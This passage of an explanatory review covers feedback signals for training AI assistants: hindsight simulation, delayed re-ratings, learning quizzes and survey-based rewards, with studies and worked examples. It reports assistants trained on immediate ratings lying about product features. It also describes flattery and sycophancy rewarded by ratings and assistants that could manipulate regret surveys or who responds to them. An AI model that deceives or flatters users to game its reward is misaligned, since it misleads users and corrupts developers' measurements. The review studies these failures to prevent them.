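Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, programming and other subjects where answers are easy to mark. Adak and colleagues caution that it may not apply to creative, social or open-ended learning. Macina and colleagues suggest rewarding assistants more widely for what users can do by themselves, but they tested the idea only in mathematics.

A quiz after a factual conversation would be the smallest step beyond testing learning in school. If the plant seller asked about the rules for sending live plants by post, a separate model could write questions from the official guidance. The seller would answer some before the conversation and others afterwards. Band and colleagues similarly rewarded paragraphs that led a reader to the right answers, although their reader could still see the paragraph during the test.

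The choice of quiz questions would determine what the assistant teaches. If the quiz covered packaging but not plant diseases, the assistant would earn no reward for warning about diseases. A developer could draw questions at random from a large set, so the assistant would have to cover the subject broadly.

Many users also don't want a lesson. Someone who asks what it costs to post a two-kilogram parcel wants the price, and will probably forget it by the next day. An assistant trained on quiz scores might quiz them about weight bands instead. The developer would have to limit the reward to conversations where the user wants to learn, and the simplest way to identify these is to ask the user.

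Forecasts could extend tests to questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Before and after talking to the assistant, the seller could estimate the chance that fewer than half of the first 100 subscribers will still be paying after five months. Once the five months are over, the developer could score both estimates with the logarithmic scoring rule introduced earlier and reward the assistant for any improvement.

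A single forecast would be a very noisy reward. Suppose the true chance that the subscribers leave is 60%, and the assistant moves the seller's estimate from 30% to 60%. If they leave, the reward is +0.69. If they stay, which happens four times in ten, it is −0.56, although the assistant's help was just as good. The average is +0.19, so the reward works over many forecasts. But nobody can score a forecast unless the seller opens the business.

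Contested and personal questions have no test of this kind. Before resigning, the seller could show that they know how long their savings would last and how many subscribers they would need to replace their salary. On a political question, users could try to explain each side's arguments. These tests would check whether people understand the choice, but a person or model would still have to choose which considerations to include and grade the explanations, and the grader's preferences would shape the reward.

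A developer could also write an answer key for the contested question itself. The assistant would then earn more reward by moving users towards the developer's opinion, and their rising test scores would look like learning.

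## Does feedback improve when users judge advice by its results?

A year later, the plant seller may have a better idea of whether the advice about resigning was good, even though nobody can write an answer key for that decision. With hindsight feedback, someone judges an answer once they know its real or simulated results. In a simulated shop, assistants trained on immediate ratings lied about products, and training on hindsight feedback prevented much of the lying. In a follow-up study, people regretted far fewer purchases after using an assistant trained on hindsight feedback.

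There is much less evidence from everyday use. In the one small study that asked people to rate real conversations again later, trust mostly fell, but the researchers didn't train a model on the new ratings. Ratings made in hindsight can also be misleading, because some users never discover that they were wrong, some bad advice turns out well by luck, and people may defend advice because they followed it.

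### Why immediate ratings reward false hope

The value of advice depends largely on what the user does with it. Someone who rates it at the end of a conversation therefore has to predict the future, and the assistant has just influenced that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe two ways to estimate an answer's value:

- Foresight value is how well the user expects things to turn out, given what they believe after the conversation.
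- Hindsight value is how well a world model expects things to turn out. A world model is a program that predicts the results of actions, and here it doesn't read the conversation.

Making the user too optimistic can raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value, because the assistant's words affect the world model only through what the user decides to do.

To measure this in a shop, the researchers scored each purchase:

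- If the shopper buys nothing, the utility is 0.
- If the shopper buys something without the feature they need, it is −1.
- If the purchase has the feature, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, and the cheapest one costs $400. Buying that one scores 1, and buying a $500 8K set scores 400/500, or 0.8. Buying a set without 8K scores −1, however cheap it is.

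Suppose another shop has no 8K televisions. If the assistant admits this, the shopper leaves and scores 0. If it claims that a certain set is the cheapest 8K model, and the shopper is 90% sure this is true, the shopper expects to score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), which is also 0.8, but actually scores −1. The shopper would rate the lie higher than the honest answer if asked immediately, but lower after the television arrives.

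The scale also includes a judgement about how bad a mistake is. A shopper who isn't sure whether the $500 set has 8K should buy it only if the chance that it does is above 56%, because below that the expected score is negative. Changing the penalty to −3 would raise this threshold to 79% and train a more cautious assistant.

Liang and colleagues also work out how much a rater can miss by judging too early. Let *N* be the number of months the rater has seen, *R* the difference between the best and worst possible month, and γ the weight of each month relative to the one before. Results still to come can then change the comparison between two answers by at most

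*R* × γ^(*N* + 1) / (1 − γ)

If *R* is 1 and γ is 0.9, the limit is 9 at the start, 2.5 after a year and 0.7 after two years. The plant seller's verdict would become much more reliable over those two years. This assumes that the seller sees what really happened and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Training in a simulated shop

Waiting for real results is slow, and deliberately giving people bad advice to see what happens would be unethical. Liang and colleagues simulated the results instead, in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, or RLHS:

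1. A program invents three products, each with a price and eight features. It lists each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The assistant sees the whole list, while the shopper has to ask.
2. A simulated shopper, who needs a particular feature, talks to the assistants of two shops and decides what to buy, if anything.
3. The world model reveals whether the purchase has the feature.
4. The shopper says which shop gave the better service, and the researchers use the preferred and rejected conversations as a training pair.

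For comparison, they trained other assistants on the shopper's choice without step 3, as in ordinary RLHF. They did the same for restaurant recommendations and online courses, with 10,000 training pairs for each task. The assistants were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters simulated the shopper and served as the rater and world model.

The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter assistant in the shop. Ratings and utility both run from −1 to 1.

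| Training | Satisfaction rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning on hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO on immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO on hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while utility fell. Since no score is below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Ratings also rose and utility fell for restaurant and course recommendations.

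Hindsight feedback gave the average purchase positive value but lowered the assistant's ratings, so a company that chose between these assistants by their ratings would release the one that lied.

The researchers then replaced the large world model with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, which predicted results less accurately. Reinforcement learning still reached a utility of 0.12. This supports their argument that a world model can be useful even when it makes mistakes, as long as the assistant can't influence those mistakes.

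### People who learned what they had bought

Liang and colleagues also tested two of the trained assistants with 200 people. Each person was told what they needed, asked an assistant about the products, decided whether to buy one, and immediately rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether their product had the feature they needed. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return their purchase.

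| Result | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings were almost the same, so an A/B test that stopped there would have missed the difference that appeared in the second ratings. People who used the assistant trained on hindsight also gave higher first ratings when it had helped them more. For the other assistant, first ratings had no significant link to utility.

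This is causal evidence, because the researchers assigned people to assistants at random. But the assistants' replies were written in advance, and participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase with a requirement they hadn't chosen. They had no money at stake and little reason to defend their decision. Someone who has spent their savings following an assistant's advice may find it harder to say the advice was bad.

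The researchers also checked whether the simulated shopper behaved like people. In ten scenarios, 30 people each chose between two shops, and the model chose the same shop as the majority every time. It also matched 95% of people's decisions about what to buy. But ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement. A model that chose the majority's shop only 75% of the time would still do so in all ten about once in 18 attempts.

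### Did honesty in the shop reduce sycophancy?

Training in the shop had some effect on how the model handled other subjects. Liang and colleagues ran TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, on an 8-billion-parameter model before and after training.

| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on tests of made-up information (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
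| How much answers shift with a user's stated preferences (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |

Hindsight feedback improved accuracy more clearly than it reduced sycophancy. It also improved results on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The change in sycophancy was less than two points, and the researchers give no margin of error for it.

One possible reason is that these shoppers had no opinion for the assistant to flatter when they asked whether a television had 8K. The assistant learned to stop falsely claiming that products had the features shoppers wanted, which is different from learning to contradict a shopper who already believes such a claim. A better test would give the shopper a favourite product that didn't suit their needs and check whether the assistant told them so.

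### What a simulation can miss

Hindsight feedback can also fail to penalize a lie. In one example, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had them, costing $770 and $950. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback said that only the $950 machine was suitable, so the shopper bought it and scored 770/950, or 0.81. The shopper learned that the racks were adjustable but never heard about the cheaper machine, and so had no reason to complain.

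The researchers call this partial hindsight. They also tried "oracle" hindsight, in which the shopper learns everything about the available products. This is easy to simulate for an invented shop, where every product's details are already listed. It is much harder for career advice, because the world model would have to predict what would have happened in a job the user didn't take.

If such predictions were good enough, they would show the loss that the critical reply prevents. Nobody sees that loss in real life because the subscription business never opens. A simulation can follow the same plant seller after each reply and compare the results.

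The simulation could also distinguish this seller from the one whose boxes cost $16 instead of $26. If the world model has the right figures, it will predict a profit for the seller with $16 boxes and penalize the false warning. But if the developer uses the assistant's own model for the simulation, it may get the cost wrong just as the assistant did, and the false warning would then be rewarded for preventing a loss that would not have happened.

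Keeping the conversation away from the world model prevents the assistant from causing errors in its predictions, but doesn't correct errors the world model already makes. A world model that was too optimistic about small businesses would reward encouragement every time, and the assistant would learn to encourage people without trying to deceive the rater. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real situations can unfold in several stages that a simple simulation won't capture, and that the same result can matter more to one user than to another.

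### Good advice and bad luck

Luck also didn't affect results in the simulated shop, since a television either has 8K or doesn't. Real results can depend on luck. For example, a popular video might rescue the plant business. If luck helps and harms all kinds of advice equally, it adds noise that a developer can reduce by collecting more ratings.

Rare disasters are a bigger problem. Suppose the seller keeps $20,000 worth of plants in a greenhouse, and frost has a 2% chance of destroying them each year. The expected loss is $400 a year, and insurance costs $300. An assistant that advises against insurance gives bad advice, but 98 of every 100 sellers who follow it will save $300 and be pleased.

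If a developer turned those verdicts into preferences, with 98% favouring the advice to skip insurance, the Bradley-Terry formula would score that advice 3.9 points higher. Collecting more ratings would only make this estimate more precise. The formula counts how many people preferred each answer, so a user who lost a business counts no more than a user who saved the price of a premium.

Simulation makes this easier to fix. A developer could run the same decision a thousand times and reward the assistant for the average result, or show the rater the whole range of results before asking for a judgement. With real users, the developer could record the size of each gain or loss instead of asking only whether the advice was good, but would still need very many users to measure rare losses accurately.

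### Asking real users again

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to collect later judgements from ordinary use. It works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini:

1. A language model checks whether a conversation is about one of nine subjects that could lead to action, such as shopping, travel or job applications.
2. If so, BITE asks the user to rate the answer from 1 to 5 for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness.
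3. It then looks for a related email in the user's Gmail account. The email must be on the same subject, and more than half of all the different words in the email and the conversation must appear in both.
4. When it finds one, BITE shows the user the original exchange and asks whether it influenced a decision and whether they would now rate it differently.
5. It also asks for permission to see the relevant websites the user visited in between.

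An email about a flight booking, for example, might prompt someone to reconsider an assistant's travel advice. But it doesn't prove that the person followed the advice or that the trip went well. The word rule could also miss obvious matches. An email with 100 different words can never match a conversation with more than 200, even if the conversation contains every word in the email.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them again, on average 44 hours later. Most of the recorded conversations (69%) were about homework.

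| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Participants mostly became more critical, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. Even that could be due to chance, because five independent tests would produce at least one *p*-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time if nothing had changed. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, yet the fall was not significant, which suggests that the test compared averages for the eight participants, not individual ratings. A few people could therefore account for much of the pattern.

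The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently emailed it to colleagues, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe, needed YouTube to understand it and ended up with less food than expected, although this wasn't one of the rated conversations. A third discussed a school project, then checked some research papers and raised the answer's rating.

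Users can't include discoveries like these in an immediate rating. But BITE's repeated questions may themselves have made people more critical. One participant said the questions had made them notice how often the assistant affirmed them. The researchers also can't separate better judgement from changed expectations or from hindsight bias, the tendency to think a result was obvious once it is known.

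People's opinions of an assistant can also change just because they keep using it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that asked 992 people to discuss relationships with an assistant on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the assistant seemed to them depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. To measure the effect of results, BITE would need a comparison group who rated their conversations again after the same delay but without a related event. To show that the later ratings produce better advice, it would also have to train an assistant on them, which its researchers didn't attempt.

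### When users never regret bad advice

A later rating helps only if the user has found out what went wrong. Sharma and colleagues' 2026 study of disempowerment found signs, in about one in 2,100 conversations with Claude, that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about one in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

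In their thumbs ratings, users tend to mark down conversations that led them to act against their values, but not those that left them with a false belief. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, some people ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of a false belief, and most went on believing it.

Whether later ratings are more accurate probably depends on whether the user finds out that the advice was bad. An angry reply from a relative shows the user that a message was a mistake. But if an assistant wrongly convinces a user that a friend is manipulative, and the user ends the friendship, they lose the chance to learn otherwise. They would still rate the advice favourably a year later, and the assistant would learn to repeat it.

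People may also defend advice because they followed it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative UK sample of 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether people had followed any advice and how they felt.

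Three-quarters of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, including more than 60% of those whose advice involved high stakes. Yet their well-being was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies, and it had been slightly worse immediately after the conversation.

People's willingness to follow advice was a poor guide to whether it would make them feel better than a chat about hobbies would. The advice may still have been useful. Everyone in the trial talked to an assistant, so the trial couldn't compare advice with no conversation at all, and the benefits of a career decision may take longer than three weeks to appear.

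Their opinions of the advice were a poor guide too. On a 5-point scale, people who had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher than people who hadn't. The gap was the same size for advice about hobbies. Followers may have benefited, been more motivated to begin with, or wanted to believe they had made a good choice. The trial can't separate these explanations, because people chose whether to follow the advice and the trial relied on their own reports of whether they had.

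If the gap has nothing to do with the quality of the advice, rewarding these ratings would teach an assistant to be persuasive. Suppose followers give an average of 4 and everyone else gives 3. An assistant that gets 60% of people to follow its advice would average 3.6, and one that gets 80% to follow the same advice would average 3.8. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice when the assistant flattered them more during the conversation. Training on ratings given weeks later could therefore still reward flattery.

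A developer could reduce this problem by asking for facts before opinions. The plant seller could report how many subscribers stayed and how much money came in, and only then say whether the advice was good. The developer could also give similar users different replies at random and compare everyone's results, including those of people who ignored the advice. Otherwise an assistant could look good because the users who followed its advice and were most satisfied were the easiest to reach.

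### Should assistants train for long-term well-being?

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI companies should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. This mode would be for personal problems and long-term goals, while ordinary preference training would still suit work such as coding and summarizing.

They argue by comparing AI assistants with human advisers. People trust a good therapist or mentor partly because that person will tell them things they don't want to hear. Training an assistant on immediate approval does little to encourage this. Companies also earn more when people keep using their products, even if a user would be better off talking to someone else.

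Harm can also build up across answers that each seem reasonable. In one example from Anderson and colleagues, a user keeps asking about someone who sends mixed romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be sensible the first time, but repeated for weeks, it can stop the user from facing the possibility that the other person isn't interested. Rating any single reply would not reveal this, so the researchers want developers to judge series of conversations by outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress towards the user's goals.

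They suggest letting users choose among three roles. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. The coach would briefly explain any objection by citing evidence or the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. It might tell the plant seller, "You told me you can't afford to lose your savings, and this plan loses $20 on each new subscriber."

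The proposed training signals range from signs that are easy to check in a single reply, such as whether it keeps sympathy separate from agreement, to comparisons of how things turned out, which take more work. The paper argues for such a mode but doesn't report training one. Its strongest evidence is about the faults of current assistants, which doesn't show that the alternative would do better.

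One objection is that general preference training is the better default, because it produces assistants most people find useful and pleasant, while a coach might annoy users who only wanted a quick answer. Anderson and colleagues agree that it should remain the default, so their proposal would barely inconvenience those users. But it would also do little for people who never choose the coach. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three styles of assistant, more than half chose to continue with the sycophantic one. The plant seller, who hopes to hear that the plan is wonderful, may well do the same.

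Another objection is that measurements of long-term well-being are too inaccurate to train on, or too intrusive to collect. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-ups can be voluntary and collect little data, and that companies already influence users' long-term outcomes without measuring them. This is a good reason to measure those outcomes but a weaker reason to train on them, because training on a noisy measure can raise the score without improving users' well-being.

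Luettgau and colleagues' trial shows how weak the signal may be. At the follow-up, people whose assistant had personal information about them scored 0.05 higher on a combined well-being scale than people whose assistant didn't. The researchers needed about 2,000 people to detect this difference. Like test scores, such a scale would be more useful for comparing finished assistants than for rewarding a single reply. Questions about a particular decision, such as whether the seller regrets resigning, would be easier to connect to the advice.

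Companies could also try to get the same benefits through product design, such as by adding a coach button and changing the assistant's instructions. This would be quicker than collecting results for months. Anderson and colleagues expect the effect to wear off if the underlying model is still trained for approval, but they don't test this. A fair comparison would give one group a coach with only new instructions and another a coach trained on later outcomes.

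The hardest objection is paternalism, the worry that an assistant trained for people's own good will impose someone else's idea of what is good for them. A developer has to decide what counts as well-being and when to measure it. The plant seller might be exhausted and short of money after six months, but proud of having tried after five years, even if the business failed. Training on the six-month feedback would produce an assistant that discourages risk, while training on the five-year feedback might produce one that encourages it.

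Anderson and colleagues would let users choose the mode, see its aims and switch it off. They admit that some paternalism would remain, because the modes' names and the way a company presents them can still steer people. Choosing a mode also isn't the same as choosing what it rewards. The seller may want a coach that finds mistakes in the figures, but get one that has learned to favor a steady income over independence.

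Regret leaves more of that judgement to the user than a general well-being score does, but an assistant could manipulate regret too. If the assistant is still talking to the seller when the survey arrives, it can say that nobody could have predicted the failure. It could also favour cautious advice, because people notice a failed business more easily than one they never started. Anderson and colleagues want training to set explicit limits on manipulation, and someone other than the assistant could conduct the survey. Even with both measures, the developer would not know how to weigh money the seller might lose against a chance the seller might miss. The seller could state those priorities before asking for advice, and the developer could then judge the assistant by them.

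## How could these signals be collected from ordinary use?

A developer could ask a small random sample of users whether they learned something, train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and use its predictions to reward the assistant. Google, Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou already recommend content this way, using questions about satisfaction, interest or plans to return. In their tests, users' answers improved and people used the products slightly more. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which an assistant was rewarded for predicted answers about learning or regret.

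The hardest problem is that few people answer, and those who do are not typical. Asking more people doesn't fix this.

### From one question to a reward

The whole process has five steps:

1. The developer picks conversations at random, such as 1 in every 200.
2. Each chosen user sees one short question, such as "Did you learn something here that you could use without the assistant?", or one short problem to solve.
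3. The developer trains a model to predict the answer from the conversation.
4. The assistant practises on other conversations, and the model's predictions become its reward.
5. The developer keeps asking new users, and compares their answers with the predictions.

The last step guards against the failure that Gao and colleagues measured, in which a proxy score kept rising after real quality had started to fall. If predicted learning rises for a month while new users' answers stay the same, the assistant has probably learned to raise the prediction model's scores without teaching users more.

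If an assistant has 10 million conversations a day and asks a question in 1 of every 200, it asks 50,000 questions a day. Someone who has three conversations a day would see one about every two months. If 5% of users respond, the developer gets 2,500 labels a day. That adds up to 175,000 in ten weeks, nearly as many as Peng and colleagues used to train WildReward. Giving users a problem to solve instead would bring in fewer results. If 1% of users finished it, the developer would get 500 a day.

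Real response rates are lower than 5%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and that fewer than 2% of those questions get a response. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a response rate of about 2% at Google. Most of the answers at Google were favourable, so a model could have looked accurate by predicting that everyone was happy. The researchers therefore counted each unhappy answer several times in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the real proportions. They also left the predictions out of the reward until the model was good enough.

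### When the people who answer are not typical

Suppose half of the 50,000 people asked learned something, and that 8% of learners answer but only 2% of everyone else does. The developer hears from 2,000 learners and 500 others, and concludes that 80% of users learned something. With 2,500 answers, the margin of sampling error is less than two percentage points, so the figure looks precise. Asking ten times as many people would reduce the sampling error, but the estimate would still be 30 points too high.

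The difference in response rates multiplies the odds:

odds among those who answer = true odds × (learners' response rate / others' response rate)

Here the true odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 4, so the odds in the survey are 4 to 1, or 80%. If the ratio is the same for every assistant, the survey still ranks them correctly. But an assistant can also change who answers. In the table, assistant C ends each lesson by telling learners it was a joy to work together, and more of them respond.

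| Assistant | Users who learned something | Learners who answer | Others who answer | Learners among those who answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 8% | 2% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 8% | 2% | 86% |
| C | 40% | 14% | 2% | 82% |

C taught fewer people than A but gets a better result. Assigning users to the assistants at random wouldn't prevent this, because users could still choose not to answer, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out.

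*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small share of users give most of the likes and complaints on many platforms, and that some of them do so strategically. Choosing conversations at random stops these users from deciding which conversations count.

The sample also has to include conversations that went badly. Kuaishou asks its question only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video, so it learns nothing from people who leave at once. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, surveyed people whether or not they had skipped the video. An assistant's developer would have to reach users who closed the tab mid-conversation, perhaps on their next visit.

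Paying people would get answers from some who otherwise wouldn't respond. If 50% of learners and 40% of everyone else answered in exchange for a free month of service, the survey would put the share of learners at 56%, much closer to the true 50%. But some people will pick any answer to get the reward, and paying many users is expensive. Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid their eight participants between $40 and $100 each for two weeks. A developer could pay a small random group and use its answers to estimate the error in the unpaid survey.

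The developer can try to correct the answers afterwards by weighting them. Each answer counts in inverse proportion to that person's chance of responding, so an answer from someone with a 2% chance counts four times as much as one from someone with an 8% chance. If these chances are right, the estimate returns to 50%. But the developer doesn't know who learned something, so it has to predict each person's chance of responding from facts it has about everyone, such as how often they use the assistant.

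Weighting answers by the size of each user group may not help much. Suppose half of users are regulars, 70% of whom learned something, and half are occasional visitors, 30% of whom did. In both groups, people who learned something answer 8% of the time and others 2%. Weighting lowers the estimated share who learned something only from 80% to 77%, while the true share is 50%, because most of the bias comes from who answers within each group.

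Weighting can still be worthwhile. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) found that response rates at Google rose with satisfaction. They trained one model to predict both a user's rating and the chance that the user would give one, then used the second prediction to weight the ratings. They limited the weights so that a few answers couldn't dominate, which left some of the bias in place. In a live test, unsatisfying experiences fell overall, with the largest drop among people who rarely answer surveys and a slight rise among those who answer most often.

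None of these remedies corrects wrong answers. The high-school students who didn't notice that a chatbot had lowered their exam scores would have given the same wrong answer even if the sample had been perfect.

### What video and social media platforms have tried

Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a one-day workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual posts or videos. One said its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variation. Predictions that weak can improve millions of recommendations on average, but they are unreliable for any single one.

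YouTube was among the platforms that described their methods publicly. Arab News reported that YouTube used a huge, continuing survey to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had recently watched, and promoted those videos. It also reported concerns that this could trap viewers among like-minded opinions. Facebook got a clearer benefit from asking people whether posts were worth their time. In a 15-day test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to that question reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

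Several platforms at the workshop said that predictions of this kind were linked to people staying longer, but in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Companies have since published more. Besides the Google, Kuaishou and *Retentive Relevance* papers, Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a test on more than 10 million people. The Kuaishou figures below cover two parts of the company's app.

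| Test | Question | Change in survey answers | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christakopoulou and colleagues (Google), over a month | How satisfying was this item? | Five-star ratings +0.48%, one- and two-star ratings −1.89% | Likes +0.53%, dislikes −1.11% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues (Meta), 14 days | How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | Not reported | Visits per user +0.03%, reported content −1.36% |
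| Meta (Facebook Reels) | To what extent does this video match your interests? | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2%, rule-breaking content −0.34% |
| Li and colleagues (Kuaishou), 7 days | Are you satisfied with this video? | Satisfied +0.5% to +0.9%, dissatisfied −0.7% to −1.1% | Watch time +0.5% to +0.6% |

These randomized tests show that sparse answers can steer a very large system. But the companies were reporting on their own systems, and companies are more likely to publish successes than failures. All four kept measures such as clicks or watch time in the ranking, and none tested whether people were better off. Answers about whether people learned something might conflict with those measures more than answers about whether they liked a video.

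The platforms' experience also suggests that surveys should ask about something specific. Changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, even after months. One platform found that it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers but could hardly improve their general well-being. The wording of the answers matters too, because people rarely choose below 4 on a five-point scale. For this reason, YouTube once offered mostly superlatives as answers, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

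### Turning rare, late answers into frequent rewards

A user may have dozens of exchanges with an assistant before answering one question, and may answer it weeks later. Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways to give the assistant feedback in the meantime.

The cheapest method is to have a model score each reply for signs that psychologists associate with well-being. It could check whether the assistant invites the user to consider another person's perspective, or helps them tolerate uncertainty instead of resolving it too soon. This gives a reward on every turn, but someone has to show that the signs predict good outcomes, or the assistant may learn to recite phrases about other people's perspectives. The developer could use its survey to check whether users report less regret after conversations that contain these signs.

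A more expensive method is to train a model to predict the final outcome from an unfinished conversation. The reward for each turn is the change in that prediction. For example, the model might start by giving the plant seller a 30% chance of being able to check the next plan alone:

| What happens | Prediction afterwards | Reward, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant praises the idea | 25% | −5 |
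| It asks how much each subscriber brings in | 45% | +20 |
| It helps the seller compare that with the advertising cost | 70% | +25 |
| The seller passes a test a week later | 100% | +30 |

The rewards add up to 70 points, the difference between the real result and the first prediction. If the seller had failed the test, the last reward would have been −70 and the total −30. As with the log score, confusing the seller and then clearing up the confusion earns nothing overall. This technique, called potential-based shaping, makes rewards more frequent without changing which behaviour earns the most.

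That guarantee depends on the last row. Most users never take the test, and if the developer stops at the 70% prediction, the whole reward comes from the model. The assistant can then earn more reward by finding conversations that the model overrates. *Surveys without Questions* (2020) provides some precedent for predicting ratings without surveys. It describes a system that estimated every customer's rating after each action. Its developers trained it without survey answers, then compared its estimates with real ones. A developer of an assistant would need to keep making that comparison, because training changes the conversations the model judges.

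The most demanding method is to compare whole conversations by how things turned out, and train the assistant to prefer those that led to less regret or more clarity. The developer would not have to decide which reply led to the outcome, but the data would arrive slowly. If 1% of the 2,500 daily answers concerned a major decision and a fifth of those users answered again months later, the developer would get five results a day, or about 1,800 a year. It would then have to match them with results from similar users who had received different advice.

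### Adding signals together or setting limits

A developer with several signals has to combine them. The usual method is a weighted sum:

reward = *w*₁ × predicted liking + *w*₂ × predicted learning + *w*₃ × accuracy

The choice of weights can bring back the goal the new signals were meant to replace. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a video app whose reward is a weighted sum of viewing time, likes, shares and comments. Its developers set the weights based on how each signal related to the time people later spent in the app, so the reward favours whatever increases that time.

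Adding the measures together also lets a good score on one offset a bad score on another. For example, the warm reply beat the critical one when thumbs ratings had enough weight.

Setting a limit prevents that trade. The developer could reward liking and learning on condition that no more than 1% of replies conceal a serious problem. In practice, training can add a penalty for concealment that rises when the rate is above 1% and falls when it is below. The reward is still a sum at any given moment, but the developer chooses the acceptable failure rate rather than the size of the penalty. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues instead fixed their tutor's penalty in advance and had to try several sizes.

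Besides limits on manipulation, Anderson and colleagues want explicit limits on unjustified agreement and on encouraging users to escalate. Helpfulness, support and truthfulness would remain separate goals, and their weights could change with the role the user has chosen.

Google's experiment partly tested this idea. Christakopoulou and colleagues first multiplied the engagement reward by the predicted chance that the user was satisfied. This reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. Giving no reward when the chance was below 75% worked better. For example, under simple multiplication, an item with an engagement score of 10 and a 50% chance of satisfying the user earns 5 points, while an item with a score of 5 and a 90% chance earns 4.5. With the threshold, the first item earns nothing.

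Sharp thresholds are risky when predictions are poor, so Bakhshi and colleagues ignored the predicted chance of a favourable answer when it was between 38% and 76%. Videos above that range got a fixed bonus, and videos below it got a penalty that grew as the predicted chance fell.

A limit works only if the developer can detect what it forbids. The developer would also need separate limits for particular groups of users, because the model Williams and colleagues trained could meet a 2% limit on harmful replies while harming every gullible user.

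### The costs of asking

Occasionally asking people one short question doesn't seem to drive them away. In *When a Voice Assistant Asks for Feedback*, Deng and Murari (2021) compared Amazon customers whose voice assistant sometimes asked a question like "did that answer your question?" with customers whose assistant never did. In data from 50,000 people, they found no reliable difference in how much the two groups used the assistant over three, six or eight weeks. The assistant asked after fewer than 1% of interactions, close to the 1 in 200 in the example.

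More frequent questions may wear people out. In records of ordinary use, the least active customers' willingness to respond stopped rising at about three questions a week, while the most active customers' willingness kept rising up to five. Some annoyed customers told the assistant to shut up. Solving a two-minute problem takes much more effort than answering yes or no, so these results don't show that people would put up with regular tests.

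Better signals also tend to contain more private information. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, but a test records what they don't know, and a follow-up might record how a divorce or a new job turned out. The developer has to keep each follow-up response linked to the original conversation, possibly for months. In BITE, Gebreegziabher and colleagues limited the risk by keeping browsing records on users' own computers unless they agreed to share them. An assistant's developer could also delete a conversation after calculating the score.

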